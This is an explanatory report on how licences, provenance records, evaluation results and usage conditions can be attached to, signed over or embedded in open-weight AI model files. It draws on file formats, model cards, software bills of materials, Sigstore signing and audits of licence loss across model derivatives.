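# Binding usage conditions and provenance records to AI model weights

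## What a weight file contains and how a record can be bound to it

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, produced by training, that determine what it does with an input. A developer can keep them private or publish them. If the developer publishes them, the model is called an open-weight model, and anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The weights usually come with text describing where the model came from, what it is for, how it scored on tests, and on what terms others may use it. This text is stored in ordinary files alongside the weights, so someone can copy the weights without it, and the model will run just as well.

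Several groups of researchers and companies want to tie such records more firmly to the weights, because publication can't be undone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that hosting sites can take a model down, which puts a real barrier before casual misusers, but that nobody can reach the copies people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The developer of a closed model can fix a fault for every user at once, whereas anything the developer of an open-weight model wants later holders to know or obey has to accompany each copy.

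### The numbers and the files around them

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in each layer is multiplication by weights, which are arranged in grids called matrices. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) writes the last step as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the list of numbers that the layers have computed from the text so far, W and b are weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into a probability for every possible next token. Changing the values in W changes these probabilities. The weights include no readable text giving the developer's name or the licence.

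A weight file therefore needs a description that lets software locate the numbers it needs. In safetensors, a common format, a short readable header comes first and the numbers follow. *Metadata Parsing*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, which runs the largest hub for model downloads, shows the header of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with about 137 million parameters. One entry names a block of 768 numbers, gives their type (32 bits, or four bytes, each) and marks where the block starts and ends, 3,072 bytes apart. The header also has a field for free text, which anyone can rewrite without changing the weights.

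A model release contains more than weights. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group on AI security, lists configuration files, which give the number and size of the layers; tokenizers, which split text into tokens; and training logs. Most developers add a licence and a model card, which describes the model's purpose, training data and test results. They seldom include the training data or training code, so many writers distinguish "open-weight" from "open source".

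An invented model makes the rest easier to follow. A company trains Larch-8B, with 8 billion parameters, and publishes the weights as two-byte numbers, 16 gigabytes in all. Four records accompany them:

- a training record, which lists the data sources and states that the company filtered out texts on making pathogens;
- a statement of intended use, as a general assistant and not for medical decisions;
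- an evaluation result: in a safety test, the model declined 94 of 100 harmful requests;
- a licence, which requires credit to the company and forbids covert surveillance.

Within a month, one person has quantized Larch-8B to fit on a laptop, another has fine-tuned it on customer-service chats, and a third has merged the fine-tuned version with a model of the same shape from another source.

These changes affect the four records differently. The training record remains accurate for the original model but is incomplete for any version trained on further data. The score of 94 applies to one exact set of weights and may be wrong after fine-tuning. The licence covers the merged model only if its terms extend to derivatives, and the merged model may also have a second parent with its own licence. The customer-service version already has a different intended use from the original.

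### What others do to the numbers

Six operations account for nearly all derivatives. Their effects show up even on four weights, say 0.12, 0.07, 0.33 and 0.08.

| Operation | What it does | The four weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training shifts some or all of the numbers | 0.13, 0.07, 0.31, 0.08 |
| Adapter | A small extra file holds a correction to add to the weights | unchanged on disk; 0.13, 0.10, 0.35, 0.14 with the correction added |
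| Merging | Averages the weights with another model's, here 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.02 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.29, 0.05 |
| Quantization | Rounds to a coarser scale, here to tenths | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Pruning | Sets small weights to zero, or cuts out whole parts | 0.12, 0, 0.33, 0 |
| Distillation | Trains a new model on the old one's outputs | unrelated, for instance −0.21, 0.40, 0.05, 0.17 |

Adapters are small because the usual method builds the correction from two thin grids of numbers. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million numbers, it trains one grid of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, then multiplies them to get a full-size correction. Together the two thin grids hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the original. A user can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it permanently into the weights, after which the file layout does not show that an adapter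 was used.

Quantization shrinks a weight file by storing each number in fewer bits. With four bits per number, which allow only sixteen levels, Larch-8B takes up roughly 4 gigabytes instead of 16, plus a little extra for the scale factors that map the levels back to ordinary values. Merging combines models' numbers position by position, so it usually requires models of the same shape, though they need not contribute equally.

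Unlike the other cases, distillation trains a separate "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The student may differ in size and architecture, and it need not share any parameter values with the teacher. A search for traces in the parameters therefore has little to compare, and only the student's behaviour remains as evidence.

People also chain these steps. The merged Larch has been through fine-tuning and averaging, and the next user may quantize it.

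### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value. A toy version starts from zero and, for each number in the file, multiplies the running value by 31, adds the number, and keeps only the last three digits. With the four weights written as hundredths (12, 7, 33 and 8), the running values are 12, 379, 782 and 250, so the hash is 250. If one weight changes from 0.33 to 0.34, the running values become 12, 379, 783 and 281, so the hash is 281. Anyone who noted down the original hash can see that the file has changed, without keeping a copy of it.

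Someone who wants the 0.34 can defeat the toy hash by also setting the last weight to −0.23, which brings the result back to 250. Real hash functions are designed to prevent this. SHA-256, a standard one, gives a 256-bit value. Altering a single bit of the input changes about half of the output bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same value. This sensitivity also means that quantizing a model changes its hash. The quantized weights in the table, 10, 10, 30 and 10, have a toy hash of 460. Comparing hashes therefore can't show whether a file is a faithful four-bit copy of Larch-8B or a model from another company.

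A hash alone does not show who vouches for a file, because an attacker who swaps the file can swap the published hash too. A digital signature links the hash to a signer, who holds a secret number called a private key and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the hash of a document to produce the signature. The verifier checks it using the claimed signer's public key and the same hash function, as described in *FIPS PUB 186-5 (Draft)* from NIST, the US standards institute. According to the final text, NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, a signature reveals unauthorized changes, authenticates the signer, and gives the recipient evidence to show a third party that the signer did sign.

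For Larch-8B, the company writes and signs a short statement that the weights with a given hash declined 94 of 100 harmful requests. If someone edits 94 to 99, the signature check fails. If someone edits the weights, the signature is still valid, but the hash in the statement no longer matches the file. A user who checks both the signature and the hash will notice either change. These checks can't show whether the model really declined 94 requests, because a company can validly sign a false score. The Coalition for Secure AI openly accepts this limit. Under its scheme, users decide which signers to trust and stop trusting any who turn out to have made a false claim. The Coalition also asks for a new signature whenever somebody fine-tunes, distils or quantizes a model, because the old one cannot cover the new weights.

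### Four degrees of binding

The proposals differ most in how tightly they fasten a record to the weights.

An *attached* record is text in the header, on the model card or in a registry. It informs readers, but deleting it takes seconds and leaves the model unchanged.

A record is *tamper-evident* if anyone who checks it can detect any change. The signed statement about Larch-8B is tamper-evident, but a user who never runs the verification won't detect a change. A holder can also delete the signature altogether, and the unsigned model will look suspicious only where people expect models to be signed.

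An *embedded* record is stored in the parameters themselves. The company might shift many of Larch-8B's weights very slightly, in a pattern that only a holder of a secret key can find, or train the model to give an odd fixed answer to a secret prompt. Anyone who copies the weights then copies the mark too. An embedded mark has little room for data, so it would more plausibly carry an identifier than a whole licence, and the identifier would point to a record stored elsewhere. Later changes to the weights may also gradually erase the mark.

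With an *enforcing* record, the model does not run unless certain conditions hold. A licence check in code beside the weights would not achieve this. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that anyone who holds a model can trivially disable safety tools outside it. A licence check is no harder to remove than a content filter. Enforcement needs weights that are useless in the form people receive, such as encrypted weights that only an approved chip can unlock. Casper and colleagues add that such a release is not open-weight in the traditional sense, since users cannot run the full model independently.

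None of the four ways of binding a record to a weight file makes the record true. A false training history can be stored in the header, covered by a signature or embedded in the parameters, and a locked chip can enforce usage conditions based on that false history.

### Willing and unwilling holders

How tightly a record must be bound to the weights depends on who has the copy. A cooperative holder, such as a hospital's engineer who downloads Larch-8B, wants to know that the file is the company's and that the score is for that file, and will run a signature check if the tools make it easy. The risk is that the record gets lost by accident, as when a conversion program does not copy the header text or someone re-uploads the file without the model card. Attached and tamper-evident records suit this kind of holder well.

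The unwilling holder wants to remove the record or replace it with a different one. Xu and colleagues give two cases from 2024. In the first, an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face, and the head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal model that an employee of a business partner had leaked. In the second, the team behind Llama3-V built it on another group's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without proper credit, then admitted this and withdrew the model after public scrutiny. A signature on the original release would have prevented neither case, because a person who renames a model does not pass the signature on.

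A developer whose licence is being ignored worries about removal of the record. Users worry about forgery, in which a false record passes as true, because a dangerous model that bears Larch-8B's name and score of 94 could do more harm than one with no record. Signatures protect well against forgery but poorly against removal. Embedded marks are designed to resist removal, and whether they also resist forgery depends on the design.

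### Marks on a model and marks on its output

The word "watermark" can be confusing because it refers to marks in either a model's outputs or its weights. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for marks in text, images, video or audio, which can help a reader judge, for example, whether a machine wrote an essay. A weight watermark helps identify whether the model on someone's server is Larch-8B or a descendant of it. A lineage test has the same purpose but needs no planted signal, because it compares two models for similarities that independent training would not produce. Xu and colleagues call both methods "fingerprinting", "invasive" if the developer has planted something and "intrinsic" if not.

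Many text watermarks come from a program that biases the choice of each token during generation so that the text carries a statistical pattern. The program doesn't change the weights, so anyone who runs them with other software gets text without the pattern, as Casper and colleagues note.

The two families overlap. Some developers of text watermarks train the pattern into the weights, so the model's output carries it regardless of which software runs the model. Xu and colleagues still class these as text watermarks because their purpose is to trace content, though enough output from a suspect service could also help to identify the model behind it. The secret prompt with the fixed answer is a mark on the model, but the evidence for it is text, so it can be checked even when the suspect model runs on a remote server and nobody outside can inspect its parameters.

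### The main positions

The argument for labels is that they take almost no effort to add and any tool can read them. Hugging Face already reads facts about models from the headers of their weight files and displays them. The Coalition for Secure AI, in a paper edited by staff of Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters, wants producers to sign every model they make or modify, and users to verify the signature before loading the model. Researchers on weight watermarks, among them Christ, Pagnotta and Block, put the mark in the parameters or in the model's trained behaviour, where deleting a file does not remove it. Horwitz, Zhu and Nikolic, each with co-authors, have developed methods to test whether one model descends from another even if the makers planted no mark. Clifford and co-authors describe how to lock a model to particular secure hardware, an approach that Casper and colleagues expect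 to help safety only in niche applications. Meta, with its Llama models, and BigScience, the research collaboration behind the model BLOOM, put their conditions in the licence. Advocates of open source in the strict sense reply that people should be free to use, change and share a model for any purpose.

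## The case for labels in file formats, model cards and registries

Plain text can record everything a cooperative holder like the hospital engineer needs to know about Larch-8B. The company can write it in an afternoon, and the engineer can read it without a secret key or special hardware.

Programs can read labels just as easily. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of its header. Hugging Face publishes a short script that fetches those eight bytes over the internet and then fetches only the header. The hospital could check the headers of a thousand 16-gigabyte models this way without downloading the weights.

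Labels can also reach people who will never open a weight file. Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* aims for a single card that can serve developers, policymakers and the people a model affects, though it acknowledges that writing for all of them is difficult. Ecma International's *Overview* of CycloneDX, a standard for software inventories, puts ease of adoption first among its principles and aims to identify risks for as many adopters as possible. Applied to models, these priorities favour a basic record on most models over a thorough record on a few.

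A label is also easy to correct, unlike a mark in the parameters. If the company finds a mistake in its safety test, it can edit the card the same day. Hugging Face's guide to writing cards, *Model Cards*, describes a field that links an old model to its replacement, and the hub follows these links to the latest version. People who already have a copy will see the correction only if they go back to the page.

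For developers who mean to comply, a readable label may be enough to prevent most licence mistakes. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LicenseRec, a program that compares a model's licence with the licence of an application that uses it. For 86.4 per cent of the conflicts it found in applications, the program could suggest at least one licence compatible with everything upstream, so the developers could have complied by choosing a different licence. Nobody knows how many would have followed the suggestion, but a program can make such suggestions only if licences are labelled in a standard form.

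### Fields for the licence and the parent model

The free-text field in the safetensors header is a map called `__metadata__`, in which each entry pairs one string of text with another. The format doesn't standardise the names of the entries, so one publisher might write "license" and another "terms", and a program would have no fixed entry to check. In practice the map can be nearly empty, as in GPT-2's file, where the only entry records that the weights are in the layout of PyTorch, a common software library. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a header may take up 100 megabytes, enough room for the licence, the training record and the full test report many times over.

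GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and similar programs use to run models on ordinary computers, is more orderly because its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, gives each kind of fact a named key and a data type. One key holds the licence as a standard abbreviation such as "MIT", and two more hold the licence's name and a link to it. Other keys list the training datasets, the person who quantized the model and the number of parent models, with a name, author, version and web address for each parent. In a GGUF copy of the merged Larch, these keys would give the number of parents as two and identify both.

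The GGUF specification asks writers to keep the licence text out of the licence key. Someone who receives only the weight file may therefore get the licence's name and a web address, but not its terms. These provenance keys are all optional. Software needs the model's architecture and, for quantized weights, the version of the quantization format, but it treats a missing licence as unknown and can still run the model.

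A Hugging Face model card is a text file with a block of fields at the top for the hub's software to read. The fields include the licence, the training datasets and the base model, or several base models for a merge. A company with its own licence enters "other" and adds a name and a link. The hub infers from the base-model field whether a new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy, and the publisher can correct mistakes. Visitors can filter models by licence or look up every declared derivative of Larch-8B. Many software libraries fill in some of these fields automatically when somebody uploads a model.

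### Bills of materials and packages

SPDX and CycloneDX are formats from the software industry for a "bill of materials", a list of the components in a product with the origin and licence of each. Both now cover AI models.

A record conforms to SPDX's *AI* profile only if every AI package in it has exactly one declared licence and exactly one concluded licence. The declared licence is the one found in the package, and the concluded licence is the one the record's writer believes applies. This distinction is useful for derivatives. If whoever uploaded the merged Larch put "MIT" on the card, but a hospital's lawyer read the terms of both parents and concluded that the Larch licence still governs the model, an SPDX record can show both licences.

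CycloneDX dates from 2017, and Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) is its second edition as a formal standard. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* uses an invented text-to-speech model as its example. The model's record lists an ancestor, an earlier model for predicting speech sounds, and links to that ancestor's record. It also refers to a separate entry for the training data. A reader can follow such links from a derivative to its parent and grandparent, as long as each link still works.

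ModelPack addresses the more mundane problem of files getting separated. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025) describes it as a way to package models in the format cloud companies already use to distribute software. The slides *ModelPack Bringing the OCI Standard to AI ML* show a licence file and a model card packaged with the weight files. A manifest lists the hash of every part, so, as Docker explains for software packages, the hash of the manifest identifies the whole package, including the licence file. A company can also sign the manifest.

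ModelPack includes only part of a model's metadata and treats the weight files as opaque, so its tools do not reconcile the model card with the weight files' headers. CNCF's *Advancing AI model interoperability with Docker and ModelPack* (2026) compares it with a rival, Docker's own model format, which uses different type names for the same parts, so a program that checks packages has to handle both sets. The licence stays with the weights only while people copy the package whole, because unpacking it leaves a folder of ordinary files.

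### Where intended use and test results would go

Every one of these formats has an obvious place for a licence except safetensors. Intended use and test results fit less evenly.

| Place | Intended use | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors header | Any free-text entry | Any free-text entry |
| GGUF header | Free-form description, plus a short key for the aim of fine-tuning | Free-form description |
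| Hugging Face card | Prose | Structured fields for benchmark, score, date and source |
| SPDX AI profile | Free text on limitations | Named metrics with values |
| CycloneDX | Lists of users, use cases and technical limitations | Named metrics with confidence intervals |
| ModelPack | The model card inside the package | The model card inside the package |

CycloneDX is the closest fit for Larch-8B. "General assistant" can go under use cases and "not for medical decisions" under limitations, and a program can find both. The example record gives a word error rate of 3.2 per cent for general English, with an interval from 3.0 to 3.5. For Larch's 94 refusals in 100 requests, a 95 per cent interval would run from about 88 to 97, which would be considerably more informative to a hospital than the score alone.

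SPDX relies more on prose. Its *informationAboutTraining* field takes a free-text account of the data and methods, and its *limitation* field, in version 3.1 of the terms, takes a free-text description of a weakness, such as poor accuracy for one group of people. Test scores have a more regular form, and an example SPDX record pairs a metric's name with the value 0.4669192. The GGUF specification contains a to-do note to add information on how a model should be used.

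Hugging Face has the most developed system for scores. Its *Evaluation Results* page describes small files in a model's repository that must give a benchmark, a task and a score. The benchmark must be a dataset registered on the hub, and Hugging Face approves each one during the trial period. Larch's score of 94 would qualify only if the company published its harmful requests as such a dataset, which a careful developer may not want to do. Otherwise the score goes in the model card's prose. Anyone can propose a result for anyone else's model, and the hub displays it with a "community" badge while the proposal is open, so a critic's worse score can appear beside the developer's. A "verified" badge means that the test ran on Hugging Face's own service.

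### What conversion loses and what registries add

People who want to run Larch-8B on a laptop usually convert it from safetensors to GGUF and quantize it. The conversion code of llama.cpp fills in the GGUF keys from the model card, the configuration files and guesses, then applies any corrections that the user supplies. If the user downloaded the weights without the card, the code relies mostly on guesses. Even with the card, GGUF has no dedicated keys for the test score and intended use. According to a comment in the code, it should also load an adapter's configuration file when possible, which usually names the base model. Until it does, conversion can lose the record of which weights an adapter belongs to, which is what a later user most needs to know.

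A user can deliberately remove a label with one command. Debian's manual for a GGUF editing tool lists an option that copies a file without the metadata keys the user names.

Hugging Face asks people who upload quantized versions of a model to name the original in the base-model field and to document differences in performance. If they do both, readers can recover most of the information lost in conversion by consulting the original model's card. But this is only a request, and uploaders may not follow it.

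A registry helps because it keeps the record where the holder of the weights cannot edit it. Its operator can correct an entry after publication, add a warning, or collect results from several testers. For example, EvalEval, a registry of evaluation results, stores scores apart from the model files, links them to Hugging Face pages and gives a checkmark to results that an organisation submits through its own account. A package registry adds version histories and control over who may change them.

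However, people can use a registry only if they know which model they have. They can identify it by its name or file hash, unless someone has renamed the model and quantized the file. They can then trace aQuantized copy of Larch-8B to its registry entry only through a field that names the parent model, which is another label that someone had to fill in.

### Licence labels down the family tree

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to establish how often people do fill it in. (They are a different team from the Xu and colleagues who surveyed model fingerprinting.) In October 2025 they collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face and extracted 1,033,781 links between a model and its parent. The links came from base-model fields, phrases such as "fine-tuned from" in the text of model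 cards, and name endings that indicate quantization.

The team then looked for licences that restrict use on ethical grounds, such as bans on surveillance or malware. A program scored each licence by looking for prohibitions near words for harmful uses and for references to known responsible-use licences. In a check on 200 licences, it found 81 of the 89 that had such restrictions and wrongly flagged three others. If a repository gave only the name of a recognised licence, the program scored the standard text of that licence as though the repository had included it.

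The audit starts from models with visible restrictions and no parent model, and follows their descendants for up to ten steps. The share of descendants that still show a restriction falls roughly exponentially, with a half-life of 1.31 steps (R² = 0.98). The fitted share is 59 per cent after one step, 35 per cent after two and about 20 per cent after three. A Larch that one person has fine-tuned, another has merged and a third has quantized is three steps from the original, so on this curve about one such model in five would still show the ban on covert surveillance. The large families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, all lose most of their restrictions, though at different rates.

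A permissive licence may be the right one for a descendant, so a missing restriction is not necessarily a failure. Xu and colleagues therefore also examined whether the public evidence was enough to decide which terms apply. A model fails this test if it has no recognisable licence of its own, if any of its ancestors has none, or if it merges parents with conflicting terms without resolving the conflict. A plainly inconsistent label does not make a model fail, because an auditor can see the problem. An example is a permissive licence on the child of a model whose restrictions extend to derivatives. The analysis covered 1,916 source models and 133,812 descendants.

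All source models pass, but only 38 per cent of models one step down do. The share rises above half at some depths between two and four steps, then falls to 26 per cent at six steps and 9 per cent at seven. A model with an undocumented ancestor cannot pass, so where more than half of the models at a deeper level pass, most models at that level must descend from the 38 per cent that pass one step down. Careful publishers may attract careful successors, or people may prefer to build on models with proper cards; the audit doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

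Xu and colleagues call the depth at which the share first drops to 20 per cent or less the "governance horizon", and put it at seven steps. That figure is more reassuring than the data warrant, because it depends on the cut-off. The horizon is six steps with a cut-off of 30 per cent and only one with 40 per cent, since the share is already below 40 per cent in the first generation. Most derivatives are only a few steps from their source, so the 62 per cent of first-generation models that fail matter more in practice than failures at the seventh step.

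Missing licences cause most of the failures. Among models with a licence, doubt about an ancestor increases with the depth of the lineage. Merging contributes a little. Where a merged model had both restrictive and unrestrictive parents, 6.6 per cent of publishers chose a permissive licence, against 4.5 per cent where all the parents with usable licence evidence were restrictive. Xu and colleagues found a similar difference after matching the two groups on several characteristics, but they could not balance the ages of the repositories, so changing habits may explain part of the difference.

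The audit covers one hub at one moment, so it can't show whether practice is getting better or worse. As the team stresses, it measures only what an outsider can see, and an obligation may still bind someone who can no longer see it. The team read cards, tags and licence files but not the headers of weight files, so a quantized model with an empty card and a correct GGUF licence key would count as undocumented. Some of the lineages may also be false, because the method for finding parents reported one for almost a third of the repositories that a language model, acting as judge, considered to have none. In the same check, though, the method was right about the great majority of real parents.

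### The comparison with Python packages

Xu and colleagues ran a similar analysis on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a repository of shared code, to find out whether all open ecosystems lose licence information like this. They started with packages under the GPL and similar licences, which require derivatives to keep the same terms, and scored the licences of dependent packages from 1 (as strict as the GPL) to 0 (permissive). The average score fell to 0.53 after one dependency step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. It rose to 0.78 at the sixth step, but only 80 packages were that far away. An exponential curve fits these figures badly (R² = 0.13).

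The team concludes that the collapse is specific to the way people reuse weights. A fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent's abilities automatically, but keeps the licence only if someone writes it down again. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison with Python packages supports it only weakly. The main failure among models is a missing licence, and the PyPI analysis could not have detected that failure because it excluded packages without a recognisable licence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two analyses measure different things. At the first step, the Python score also falls about as steeply as the fitted curve for models.

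However, Python's installation software uses the list of dependencies to fetch them, so a package with a wrong list breaks. By contrast, Larch's customer-service version runs well with an empty base-model field, and nobody notices the omission unless they check.

### Labels that lack the licence itself

Labels are also often lost when a model becomes part of an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues, the team behind LicenseRec, collected records of 1.6 million models and searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, for software that uses the popular ones. They examined the code to confirm that each application loads the model rather than just mentioning it. Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5 per cent) broke the team's rules, mostly because a permissive licence had replaced restrictive clauses. Applications with permissive licences built on models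 with AI-specific licences made up 84.9 per cent of the conflicts. Only 0.4 per cent of applications kept their model's AI-specific licence.

The figure of 35.5 per cent depends heavily on the rules. Jewitt and colleagues found conflicts in 1.1 per cent of the same kind of link when they used rules from an earlier study of models in open-source software, and in 3.2 per cent when they used the European Union's licence-compatibility rules. Their own rules also cover AI-specific licences. Many of these require an application to include the original terms even if its own code has a different licence, a requirement which older rules leave out. But a developer who puts an MIT licence on a program that downloads a model may mean to license only the program, and whether that breaches the model's licence is a legal question that comparing labels cannot settle. The audit does show fairly clearly that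 people who find such an application will seldom learn from its licence that the model it uses has restrictions.

A second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined models labelled with the permissive licences MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause. These let people do almost anything if they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. Of 4,077 such models, 171 included the full licence text, 197 included a copyright notice naming the rights holder, and only 132 (3.2 per cent) included both. Among 16,408 applications with the same licences, 74.2 per cent included both.

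Well-resourced publishers did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from fifteen prominent organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had complete paperwork. One widely used model for comparing sentences carries the label "Apache-2.0" without the licence text, so the developers of the 907 applications in the audit that depend on it received no text to pass on. Even when a model's paperwork was complete, the notice reached only 121 of 2,104 applications (5.75 per cent).

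Jewitt and colleagues suspect that the design of the sites explains much of the contrast. GitHub shows visitors a list of files, where programmers expect to see one called LICENSE. Hugging Face shows the card first and offers a menu of licence names. Publishers choose a name and assume they have done enough, much as the GGUF specification encourages them to. If they are right, a hub could fix the problem by inserting the standard text whenever someone picks a standard licence, though someone would still have to supply a name for the copyright notice.

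This second audit covers only three licences and only models for which the team could trace both the training data and an application. Its search by file name found 93.6 per cent of what a full scan would find, so it may have missed some licence texts. It also found that 29.6 per cent of the 1.9 million models on the hub in August 2025 declared a base model. Some of the rest are originals, but any derivative whose publisher gave no sign of its parent would be missing from the lineages that Xu and colleagues studied, so the loss of labels could be greater than their half-life suggests.

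### Making declaration compulsory

Defenders of labels can reply that all these audits describe a voluntary system. If Hugging Face refused uploads without a licence, by choice or because the law required it, the most common failure would disappear from new models. Xu and colleagues simulated rules of this kind. They picked a random share of the repositories without a recognisable licence, filled in a licence for each according to one of three rules, and recalculated the horizon, repeating the draw 500 times. The table gives the average horizon in steps and, where the horizon varied, the range covering 95 per cent of the draws in brackets.

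| Rule | 25% of gaps targeted | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the strictest terms among the ancestors | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 (7 to over 30) | over 30 |
| Take the ancestors' terms only if they agree | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 (7 to over 30) | over 30 |
| Declare a licence, with "restrictive" as the default | 7.3 (7 to 9) | 8.5 (7 to 13) | 19.8 (8 to over 30) | over 30 |

Inheritance rules achieve almost nothing until they cover nearly every gap. Many models without a licence have no licensed ancestor, so they have nothing to inherit, and each remaining gap leaves the licensing of its descendants in doubt. Compulsory declaration does better because it also covers models with no licensed ancestor, but covering half the gaps extends the horizon by only one and a half steps. At three-quarters coverage, the result depends heavily on which repositories comply.

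The horizon understates the proposal's value, though. Compulsory declaration would do the most good in the first few steps, where most derivatives are and where, as Xu and colleagues also expect, it would remove much of the doubt. A hub might quickly reach high coverage of new uploads, since it controls the upload form. The two million existing repositories would be harder to cover, since many are presumably abandoned.

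The simulation cannot test whether the new labels would be right. It treats every filled gap as settled, but real publishers who are required to choose from a menu may pick whatever lets them continue. The default makes this worse by marking a model "restrictive" when it has no ancestor with a licence, even if its maker never wanted to restrict anything. A hospital that respected such a label would give up uses that nobody had forbidden.

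## The case for signing model files

Once someone has copied a model card from its hub, nothing in the copy shows who wrote it or whether anyone has changed it since. A change to the weights is even harder to spot. Google (2025) describes models as uninspectable collections of weights, which an attacker can alter with serious effects on users. A security company demonstrated this in 2023 with PoisonGPT, an open model it edited to state a false fact and then uploaded under a slightly misspelt version of the developer's name. Google (2023) argued that signatures make such attacks detectable, because an altered model will either fail the signature check or be traceable to its signer.

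Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer have since developed a common way to sign models through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the fullest statement of the reasoning and calls its approach the "claimant model". A producer signs claims about a model, and each user decides whose claims to trust. No central authority certifies that the claims are true. The Coalition considers this an advantage because users can respond more easily to a compromised supplier and nobody has to build a system of formal guarantees first.

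The Coalition distinguishes three kinds of claim:

- An integrity claim has the form "model X has this hash, as attested by A". The maker of Larch-8B uses one to identify the exact files it released.
- A provenance claim has the form "process P made model X from inputs I, as attested by A". The inputs might be training data or a parent model.
- A general property claim has the form "model X has property P, as attested by A". The score of 94 refusals in 100 harmful requests belongs here.

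A user can test an integrity claim completely by hashing the files again, but has to take the signer's word for the other two.

People other than the developer can also sign claims about a model. An outside laboratory that repeats Larch's safety test and counts only 88 refusals can sign that result without asking the company. A hub can add claims too, for instance that it has scanned the files for malware. But once a model is signed, a hub cannot alter it without the user's check revealing the change.

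The Coalition wants producers to sign model files soon after training and users to check them shortly before use. If Larch's training system signs the weights as soon as it writes them, and the publishing system signs them again before upload, the hashes should match. If they differ, someone inside the company has changed the files between the two signings. The hospital's engineer should check the files after downloading them and ideally again just before loading the model, in case someone has altered them on the hospital's disk.

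### From a folder of files to a signature

The OpenSSF Model Signing format, or OMS, puts an integrity claim into a small file that sits beside the model. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented it as suitable for any type of model at any size. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains how the signing tool builds the file:

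1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder. It can also split large files into pieces and hash them in parallel. With pieces of one gigabyte, Larch's weights would need 16 hashes.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard structure for claims about software, which records what kind of claim this is and which files it concerns.
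4. It signs the statement, then stores statement and signature together in an "envelope", so that they can't get separated.
5. It adds what a stranger needs for the check, such as a public key or a certificate, and saves everything as a "Sigstore bundle", by default in a file called `model.sig`.

Suppose that Larch's release has four files, with these toy hashes:

| File | Toy hash |
|---|---|
| Weights | 250 |
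| Configuration | 614 |
| Licence | 87 |
| Model card | 331 |

Running the toy hash over these four values gives 832. This "root hash" identifies the whole release, so other documents can refer to the release by that one number.

One signature over the whole list of files is safer than a separate signature on each file. Red Hat points out that someone could combine validly signed files from different releases, such as new weights with an old tokenizer, and each file would still pass its own check.

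To verify the release, the engineer gives the tool the folder, the signature file and the identity she expects. The tool checks that this identity signed the statement, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. Red Hat tried this with a small IBM model. The signed copy passed, but verification failed with the message "Signature mismatch" after Red Hat deleted the model's configuration file.

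The engineer must get the expected identity from somewhere she already trusts. If she copies it from the page that offers the model, an impostor who wrote the page can supply his own identity, and his signature will pass verification. PoisonGPT's misspelt name would have worked just as well with a valid signature under that name.

Since the manifest covers the model card, fixing a typo in the card makes the check fail until the producer signs again. The producer can tell the tool to leave the card out, but then anyone can edit the card without the check failing. Labels are attractive because they can be corrected freely, and it is therefore hard to sign them without losing that advantage.

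An obvious objection to OMS is that anyone can delete `model.sig`. The Coalition considered storing the signature inside the model file but rejected the idea because each file format would have needed its own method, and the number of formats was growing. An embedded signature would also be easy to remove, so using a separate file gives up little protection against a determined holder. Supporters respond by putting the burden of checking on the user, since an organisation can refuse any model that lacks a signature from someone on its list of trusted signers.

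The Coalition also claims that signing protects intellectual property, since a stranger can't easily pass off his own model as a Larch if the company signs everything it releases. But he can still rename Larch-8B and sign it as his own.

### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

A company signing models with OMS can create a pair of keys and publish the public one, or obtain a certificate in which an established authority confirms that the key belongs to the company. It can also keep the private key in a hardware device that does the signing. All of these keys may stay in use for years, and a thief who copies the private key can sign models as the company until someone notices and users stop accepting the key.

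Sigstore, an open-source signing service hosted by OpenSSF, avoids the need to keep a long-lived signing key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training system signs a model. The system first proves its identity through an account with a provider such as GitHub or Google. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. The system signs the model, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log. Users can still verify the model years later because the log entry shows that it was signed while the certificate was valid.

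The log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or remove old ones. It hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. Anyone can prove that an entry is in a log of a million by supplying the 20 or so hashes needed to recompute the final value from that entry. The signature file contains this proof, so the engineer's tool can check it without downloading the log.

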